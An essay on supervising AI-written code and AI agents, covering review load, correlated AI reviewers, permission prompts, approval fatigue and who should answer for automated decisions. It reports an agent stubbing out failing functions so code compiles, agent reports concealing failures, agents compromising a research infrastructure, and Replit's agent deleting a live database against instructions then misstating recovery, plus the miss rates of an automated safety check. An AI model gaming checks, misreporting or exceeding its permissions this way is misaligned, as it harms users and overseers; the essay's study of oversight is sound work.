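If a hypothetical team of ten developers each submitted five changes a week, and each change took 40 minutes to review, the team would spend 33 hours a week on review. If AI raised the team's output to 2.09 times its old level, the increase that He and colleagues measured at one company, review would take 70 hours. With only 33 hours available, the team could spend 19 minutes on each change or give fewer than half of them a full review.

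The median change at that company also grew from 35 lines to 61. If reviewing time grew in proportion, the hypothetical team would spend about 121 hours a week on review, or 12 hours per developer.

The company makes customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, and staff could use AI coding tools without a spending limit. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers had started using AI in different months, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

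The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. Some of that rise came from company-wide trends, and the main estimate of AI's own effect is a rise to 1.46 times the earlier level. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates. But reviewers had to deal with the extra changes whatever the cause. The company's total volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

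| Share of changes that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers now submit 310 changes for every 100 they used to submit. Roughly 65 of the 310 get a written comment from a person, up from 39 of the original 100, so people are doing more detailed reviewing than before. But about 99 get no human review, up from 11.

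Approvals without a comment rose from just over half of all human reviews to about 70%. This doesn't prove that reviewers were rubber-stamping, since a short, correct change may need no comment, but changes were getting longer over the same period. After a person first looked at them, changes with the company's "created by AI" label took about 20% longer to merge than unlabelled changes of similar size.

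He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

The reading the company gave up may not have been catching much. But these measures could easily miss a decline, because developers revert only the faults they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, so they do not rule out damage that takes longer to appear.

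Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (small recorded changes) by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, but releases rose by only 30%.

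The explanation they favour is that human work such as review limits how much finished software a team can produce. In their model, each stage combines the material from the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the stage's output is

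Y = [½·X^(−3) + ½·H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

The study doesn't isolate review from the other human work before a release, such as deciding what to build. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces they examined. A team saves more time by not generating a feature that nobody will use than by reviewing it faster.

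### Who signs for the code

Some projects have responded with rules about responsibility. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. According to *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, AI agents must not add this line because only a human can legally give the certification. The person who submits the change must also review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

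It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* traces the rule to a late-2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The developer Sasha Levin promised to write down the consensus but did not commit to enforcing it. Like Oregon's "it's on me" promise, a sign-off identifies who is to blame without showing that they read anything. Sign-offs probably work better in the kernel than in most offices, because contributors depend on the maintainers' goodwill and may find it harder to get later work accepted if they are careless.

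The kernel's rules also ask contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line, which originally had to name the model. In July 2026 a patch from Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. He argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and little useful information to anyone else. But if programmers later discover that one model often makes a particular mistake, they can no longer search for the changes it helped to write. Another proposal, *Documentation*, would have removed the disclosure rule but kept the submitter's responsibility.

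Amazon reportedly adopted a stricter rule, though it denies this. In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes.

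Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the *Financial Times*' claim that an early version of a meeting document blamed "GenAI-assisted changes" and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. It also cites CNBC's report of an internal note that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon could be planning extra checks without requiring senior approval, so the two accounts don't contradict each other on every point.

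Amazon has acknowledged a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", where production means the systems customers are using. The Stack reports that the company introduced it after an earlier disruption at its cloud business.

Requiring senior approval would put the extra work on the people with the least time for it. Suppose three of the invented team's ten developers are senior and have to approve everything from the other seven. At the higher output, they would review 73 changes a week between them, which would take each of them about 16 hours. If Amazon's account is right, reading code more carefully would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the engineer needed to find out whether the wiki was up to date.

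### The case for reading less

Programmers can check code in ways that have no equivalent for a letter or a painting. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A type checker examines the code without running it and rejects mismatches, such as an attempt to multiply a date by a name. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Another AI can also review the code. Teams can repeat all these checks in the same way after every change.

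A test provides the outside evidence that verification requires by showing whether the program returns the right answer. Human reviewers mostly predict what code will do by reading it, and they get tired. If a team has thorough tests, an hour spent adding another may prevent more faults than an hour spent reading code.

The most ambitious example so far is the rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes how he used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. He wanted to get rid of recurring memory faults, many of which Rust's compiler can detect. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has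 an interest in presenting the project as a success.

The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that code which had already passed the compiler would free the same memory twice.

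The finished change added just over a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 3,400 hours to read it, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Sumner relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux alone. He merged the port once every test passed on every supported system, with none skipped or deleted.

He estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers a year, while the AI cost about $165,000. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the port since June. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his copy of Claude Code and found the names of hundreds of Rust files in it.

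Sumner still did a lot of checking himself. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. During the run he read the output, looked for recurring problems and changed the AI's instructions to prevent them. He compared much of the new code with the old by eye and confirmed that the tests were really running. He focused mainly on the process that produced the code, and read individual lines as a sample of how well it was working.

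### What the checks left out

A check catches only the faults its specification covers. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that returns an empty list every time would also meet that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contains every original item. A person has to notice that this requirement is missing, which is hard in the same way as noticing that a letter leaves out a deadline.

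Claude did something similar during the port. When Sumner asked it to make all the code compile, it replaced some functions that contained errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the function's work. Sumner noticed and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The tests would probably have exposed many of the stubs later, since an empty function rarely returns the right result.

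After Claude translated a program from Zig to Rust and all the tests had passed, people still found 19 faults that the old version did not have. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program updated a list inside an "assert", a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the code inside its assert in every version of a program. Rust removes the statement that Claude used from the version that users receive, so the list was not updated and a feature for reloading web pages sometimes broke. The developers' test version kept the statement and worked properly. The translation would have looked faithful to a reviewer who compared the two lines.

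Another fault was easier to see in the code. Claude had used a temporary number, with a comment calling it a "stand-in" until a later phase, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests evidently never used that many names, but a search for leftover placeholders might have found the comment in seconds.

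Rust's compiler has a similar weakness. It can rule out certain memory faults, except in passages that programmers mark as "unsafe" and take responsibility for checking. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked this way. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a complaint from two days after the merge that one function could produce invalid references to memory although it was not marked unsafe. The proposed fix was to add the mark. The compiler's assurance therefore depended on the code being marked correctly, and an AI had done the marking as well as writing the code.

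Prisma runs its customers' programs on the port and found it more reliable than the old version. The company still wants people to audit the unsafe code and rework the translation in pieces small enough for a human to reason about.

Nineteen known faults in a million lines is a good result, but a port is unusually well suited to automated checks because the old program already specified what the new one should do, and the tests existed before the translation began. For a new feature, a team often has only a short description. If AI writes both the code and the tests from that description, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but the AI assumes 30 days after purchase. It may write a program that rejects valid returns and a test that checks that they are rejected. Someone who knows the shop's policy could find the mistake by reading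 the test, without reading the rest of the code.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second reviewer helps most when it catches errors the first one misses. Two copies of the same AI learned from the same data, so they may tend to miss the same errors. Giving the reviewer a fresh start, as Sumner did, keeps the author's reasoning from influencing it but doesn't supply knowledge that both copies lack.

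Some evidence for this comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. AI reviewers were still useful additions to a human panel, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

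The result is a reason to doubt that a second AI reviewer adds as much as the first. But reviewing papers is different from reviewing code, and overlap in the faults that reviewers find is only indirect evidence about the faults they miss, since two perfect reviewers would overlap completely and miss nothing.

The size of the loss depends on how strongly the misses are correlated. Let each reviewer have a detection rate d, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that gets past both is

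(1 − d)² + ρ·d·(1 − d)

Of the errors that the first reviewer misses, the second catches a share d·(1 − ρ). Suppose there are 1,000 faulty changes and each reviewer alone would catch 70%, so that the first leaves 300:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Caught by the second reviewer | Missed by both | Second reviewer's detection rate on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 168 | 132 | 56% |
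| 0.5 | 105 | 195 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 42 | 258 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 0% |

A team that assumes its two AI reviewers make errors independently would expect 90 faulty changes to get through. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, more than 180 would get through.

After an AI reviews code, a weaker second reviewer with different blind spots can be more useful than a stronger one that shares the AI's. If the AI misses 300 errors, a person who catches only half of all errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's, would find 150 of them. A second AI that catches 70% of all errors, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first AI's, would find 105. The person loses this advantage if automation bias leads them to accept the AI's verdict, so they should look at the change before reading the AI's review. People can share blind spots too, for instance when two colleagues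 learned the same mistaken rule from the same manager.

A team can estimate the correlation between two AI reviewers' misses by planting realistic faults, a method employers can also use to test human reviewers. Suppose the team plants 100 faults and each AI reviewer misses 30. If their misses were unrelated, about nine faults would be missed by both. If both miss the same 20, the correlation is about 0.5, and the team would probably do better to replace one of them with a different model, a person or more tests.

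He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. With its 33 hours, the invented team could spend an hour on each of the 20 riskiest changes, such as those that affect payments or passwords, and 20 minutes on each of another 39. Only tests and AI reviewers would check the remaining 45 or so. This is a better use of the time than spending 19 minutes on every change, provided the team can tell which changes are risky. A change to the wording of an error message is probably safe to leave to the tests, unless another program depends on that wording.

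Reading less of the code is harder to reconcile with the other purposes of review. The kernel's rule requires the submitter to review *all* AI-generated code, so someone who read only "a lot of the code", as Sumner says he did, could not honestly submit a change like his to the kernel. A company can make one engineer answerable for a million lines, but that engineer answers more for a process and a set of tests than for code they understand.

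Sumner's team kept most of its knowledge of the code because the Rust port closely copies the structure of the Zig original. He says anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. A new feature has no earlier version that the team already understands, so if AI both writes and reviews it, the first person to read the code may be the engineer who has to repair it during an outage.

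## Supervising AI agents while they work

AI agents run programs, change files and send messages as they work, and reviewing their code afterwards can't undo those actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

The same problem arises outside programming. Suppose a company has an agent merge duplicate customer records, and while doing so the agent emails a copy of the list to the wrong address. The merged list may still be correct, and a reviewer who checked it against the original records would then find nothing wrong. Only someone able to block the email before it was sent could have prevented the leak.

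### Prompts, limits, logs, alerts and stop controls

A supervisor can have several controls over an agent, and they make different demands on her:

| Control | What it does | What the supervisor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Holds an action until she approves it | Understand the action and its effects |
| Action limit | Rules out some actions in advance | Foresee what could go wrong |
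| Log | Records what the agent did | Read it, and know what looks wrong |
| Alert | Draws attention to an unusual action | Respond in time, and recognise false alarms |
| Stop control | Halts the agent | Notice the problem before the damage is done |

A permission prompt lets a supervisor approve or reject an agent's action, but it may leave out information she needs to decide well. For example, she can easily approve a request to merge records 4,100 to 4,900, but she can't tell whether the merge is right without knowing what those records contain.

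In over-the-loop supervision, the supervisor sets action limits beforehand, so they need no attention while the agent works. She might allow merges, forbid deletions and cap the agent at 50 changes an hour. If she didn't think to restrict email, these limits won't prevent a leak by email.

A log prevents harm only if someone reads it in time. It should record the agent's actions automatically instead of relying on the agent's summary, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. Alerts save the supervisor from reading the whole log, but she'll soon ignore them if most are false.

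Stop controls also depend on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The shutdown could limit further damage, but the agents had already caused some before the company discovered the problem.

### How many agents one person can supervise

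Suppose one person supervises 12 agents. Each asks four questions an hour, and each question takes two minutes to answer properly. The supervisor then needs

12 × 4 × 2 = 96 minutes

of attention every hour.

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a paper from 2004, used "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can control at the same time. They estimated it as

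FO = AT / IT

Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with that robot. If an agent works for 15 minutes between questions and each question takes two minutes, fan-out is 15/2, or 7.5.

The supervisor can answer 30 questions an hour, and each answer keeps one agent busy for 15 minutes, so she can keep an average of 7.5 agents working. A dozen agents would therefore get no more done than seven or eight, because they would spend the rest of their time waiting for her. Olsen and Wood call this limit the fan-out plateau, and warn that adding robots beyond it can make results worse if the extra robots still need attention.

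Olsen and Wood tested the equation with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. People raced each other for cash prizes in groups of eight, and each person had 18 robots available. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots were simple and stopped at every obstacle. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, they kept an average of 5.1 moving, and 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they calculated it from the other two quantities in the equation. It stayed about the same across the different robots in these races, as it should if the equation holds, but not when people could barely keep one robot moving.

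Someone supervising a dozen agents may need more than two minutes per question. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing and remembering take longer when there are more robots. If these two steps add a minute to each question, fan-out falls from 7.5 to 5.

Fan-out also measures how many robots a person can keep busy, which may be more than she can keep from making mistakes. The simulated robots never crashed, and they stopped when they got stuck. An AI agent that misunderstands its task may keep working, and it would count as active while it merged the wrong records. The players were also racing for money, and few people could keep up that effort all day. In a later simulation, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may be more effective when working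 below maximum capacity.

The supervisor with 96 minutes of questions could answer them in batches. If she spends one of the two minutes per question remembering what the agent was doing, answering an agent's four questions together would take five minutes instead of eight. Twelve agents would still take up the whole hour, and each would need other work while it waited. If she approved three-quarters of the actions in advance, the remaining 12 questions would take 24 minutes. She could also answer all 48 questions in 24 minutes by spending 30 seconds on each, but she would approve many actions without understanding them.

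OpenAI's researchers already work with agents on this scale. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. This ratio doesn't measure fan-out, because an agent can run for hours without making useful progress. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which could be anything from a small correction to a rescue. OpenAI used software to classify the tasks.

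### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

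This decline fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. But people who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them, which could explain part of the decline. And fatigue can't explain why most testers missed the command even early on. They worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so developers may be more careful on real projects.

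Anthropic used the experiment to justify making an automated check the default in Claude Code. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the difference was large. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. Asking these testers to approve the commands that passed would have added very little protection.

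Users are much more critical of plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because they care about what the agent is going to do. Some rejections may only mean that the user wants a different approach. Approving a plan offers limited protection if the agent departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions.

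Careful code review doesn't guarantee careful supervision either. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The 61% could include developers who hardly look at requests to read files but examine every deletion. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, so the survey can't show that awareness makes people careless.

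*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Their decisions about an agent's actions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Trust and time pressure affected how closely they looked. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue.

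### Experience and fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has her own work to finish and must also judge the agent's actions, which arrive faster than she can read them. She starts approving them out of habit, and her own skill fades. If the supplier trains later models on her approvals, it may reward confident summaries that tired people accept, which could make the next agent harder to supervise.

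One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching and stepping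 in (being on the loop).

But interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were watching whether the work was going well, which is different from checking whether each command was safe. They may also have been attempting harder tasks that needed more help.

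The argument about training is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues present that feedback loop as a possibility. Their account of tired supervisors has better support, including the finding that the testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest dividing long tasks into shifts and watching for reviewers whose approval times fall while their approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

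*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who share supervision with other agents. They let these agents carry out routine checks but keep certain points for their own judgement, partly so that they still understand the work. This leaves people with fewer questions to answer, but it works only if the checking agents raise the right ones.

### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025, a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system, and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

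One of Lemkin's instructions to the agent was to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), but evidently nothing forced the agent to wait for him. A written instruction is one more input to the software, and the agent may not follow it. A permission prompt works only if the action cannot go ahead without an answer.

An enforced prompt would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse. He would probably have noticed a request to delete data during a freeze, but he might have missed it if it had been the fiftieth request of the day or hadn't made clear that the data was live. An alert or a stop button would probably have come too late, since deleting a database can take only seconds.

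Denying the agent any authority over live data would have been the most reliable protection, because it wouldn't have depended on Lemkin's attention. Replit adopted this remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent but the agent can't change anything.

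A good log and a tested way to restore the data would have helped after the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution, because it is also generated text, not a record of what caused the deletion.

### Approving only what is costly or hard to undo

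If people stop reading prompts when there are too many, one remedy is to ask only about irreversible or expensive actions. Anthropic analysed almost a million actions by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones. Reviewing all 1,000 for 15 seconds each would take more than four hours, whereas reviewing only those eight for five minutes each would take 40 minutes and leave time to open the relevant files.

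Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such rules would cost Anthropic money because it sells agents, but its experiment supports this argument. The company also advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The main objection to selective approval is that someone must first sort the actions correctly. If the sorting labels a dangerous action as safe, the supervisor never sees it. Let m be the share of dangerous actions that the sorting misses. Let d₁ be the supervisor's detection rate when she sees every action, and d₂ her rate when she sees only the selected ones. Selective approval catches more dangerous actions if

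(1 − m)·d₂ > d₁

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rough value for m. An early version of its automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. If m is 17% and d₁ is 13.6%, as in the experiment with testers, d₂ must be above about 16%.

Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts would barely help by itself. The supervisor would also have to spend the time saved examining the remaining requests more carefully. If that raised her detection rate to 50%, she would catch about 42% of all dangerous actions, three times as many as when she saw every request. No experiment described here has shown that people would reach that rate.

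Reversibility is hard to judge because it depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a working backup. Lemkin's data turned out to be recoverable after the agent had told him it wasn't, but the opposite mistake, relying on a backup that doesn't work, would be much worse. Reading a file doesn't change it, but if doing so leaks a password, nobody can make that password secret again. An employee can easily undo one mistaken merge of customer records, but undoing 5,000 might take weeks, so the sorting also has to account for scale and the effort of undoing.

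It is also hard to tell what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Letting individual users decide which actions need approval has produced poor results. Anthropic found that almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having an AI model review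 the actions.

An organisation can improve on this by having people who know its systems sort the actions, and by requiring approval for any action they haven't classified. For the customer records, a database administrator could allow individual merges and require approval for deletions, emails and any batch of more than 50 changes. She could then check a random sample of the actions that went through without approval. If the sample included an email to an outside address, she would know her list had a gap, but only after the email had been sent.

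## Reasons for leaving a decision to a person

A database administrator who blocks an agent's deletions is worried about mistakes. If the agent never made any, she could stop approving its work. Decisions about people may be different. If software allocated public housing exactly as accurately as housing officers do, some people would still want an officer to decide, for reasons other than accuracy.

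Two legal scholars reject a general right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds that such a right is not justified by accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning or the wider effects on society. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. There could still be good reasons to leave some decisions to a person, and the arguments for doing so appeal to accountability, respect, judgement and control.

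### A clerk who reads out the score

Two housing offices might use the same software to score applications. In one, the software emails the refusals. In the other, a clerk receives the scores and tells applicants the result in person, but she isn't allowed to change it. Both offices would refuse the same people for the same reasons.

Some applicants may prefer to hear bad news from a person, but a clerk who only passes on a decision does little else for them. She can't correct a mistake or make an exception for someone who is ill, and it would be unfair to blame her for a wrong refusal. Good reasons for leaving a decision to a person therefore apply only when that person has the power to decide.

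Nevada planned to give a human referee a role somewhere between this clerk's and a real decision-maker's. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), software would read the transcripts and documents from hearings on unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling. The referee would sign the ruling if she agreed. If she didn't, she would revise it and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. Nevada wanted to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee could revise the ruling, which the clerk can't do, but she could hardly read the transcript in five minutes, and she might hesitate to disagree if every disagreement set off an investigation.

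### Someone to answer for it

The argument from accountability goes as follows:

1. When a grave decision goes wrong, someone should have to explain it, take the blame and put it right.
2. A machine can't do any of this in the sense that matters, because it has nothing to lose and can't owe anyone an apology.
3. It is unfair to blame people for what they could not control.
4. So a person must control each grave decision, which means making it.

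The third premise leads to a problem that Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), saw with machines that learn. A machine's manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator then answers for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers which ground was hard to cross and steers itself accordingly. If it drives into a hole, the operator didn't command it to and the program was sound, but the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

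He doubts that human checking can close it. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the software if an expert could check every diagnosis.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a person must make a decision in order to control it. The head of a hospital answers for its infection rate even though other staff do the work of preventing infections. A housing director can answer for software that wrongly refuses 2% of applicants if she knew the rate, chose to accept it and provided a way to correct mistakes. Matthias's rover also kept learning after its launch, but many current AI systems don't change between updates, so an organisation can at least test the version it uses.

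A defender of the argument can reply that the director can explain why she chose the software, but a family that has lost its home wants to know why the software refused them. This is a good reason to have someone who can investigate and explain individual cases, but a weaker reason to have that person make every decision, including the thousands that nobody disputes.

### The moral crumple zone

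Putting a person in charge can also lead people to blame the wrong party when something fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which was full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

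Elish also describes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and a pilot wrongly raised the nose until the plane stalled. The plane then tilted so steeply that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

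Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects that people blamed them alone, when designers and managers had shaped what they could see and do. She chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often this happens, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public learned of this, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

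If blame should follow control, an organisation needs a way to tell who has control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for meaningful human control. They developed these for the debate on autonomous weapons and then applied them to self-driving cars. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

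The clerk who reads out the score satisfies neither condition. Her office could satisfy both without her if its software took account of urgent medical needs and a director who understood how it worked took responsibility for its refusals. A human in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. But the tracking condition is hard to test, because an office may not discover that its software leaves out an important reason until a case depends on it.

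### Being heard

The argument from respect starts with the person affected:

1. Someone who may lose a home, a job or their freedom should be able to put their side of the case.
2. This requires a listener who can understand them and change the outcome.
3. A machine can't listen in this sense.
4. So the decision should belong to a person.

Huq tests this against the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check confused the records. The mistake was found only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq thinks the case is misleading, although it seems to show why people need a human decision-maker.

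He doubts that people are always more respectful than machines. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a stranger who dislikes her and judges her in a few minutes. She might find a form on a screen less humiliating. The law also does not generally treat personal participation as essential, since most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer.

He also argues that appeals to a person can create more errors than they correct, because the people who appeal aren't always the ones with a good case. Suppose software refuses flats to 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Two hundred appeal, including 25 of those 50. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will correct 20 of the 25 wrong refusals, but will also wrongly accept 35 of the other 175 applicants. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 65, and each flat given in error is one that another family can't have. Huq would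 rather spend money on better data and audits than on appeals, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

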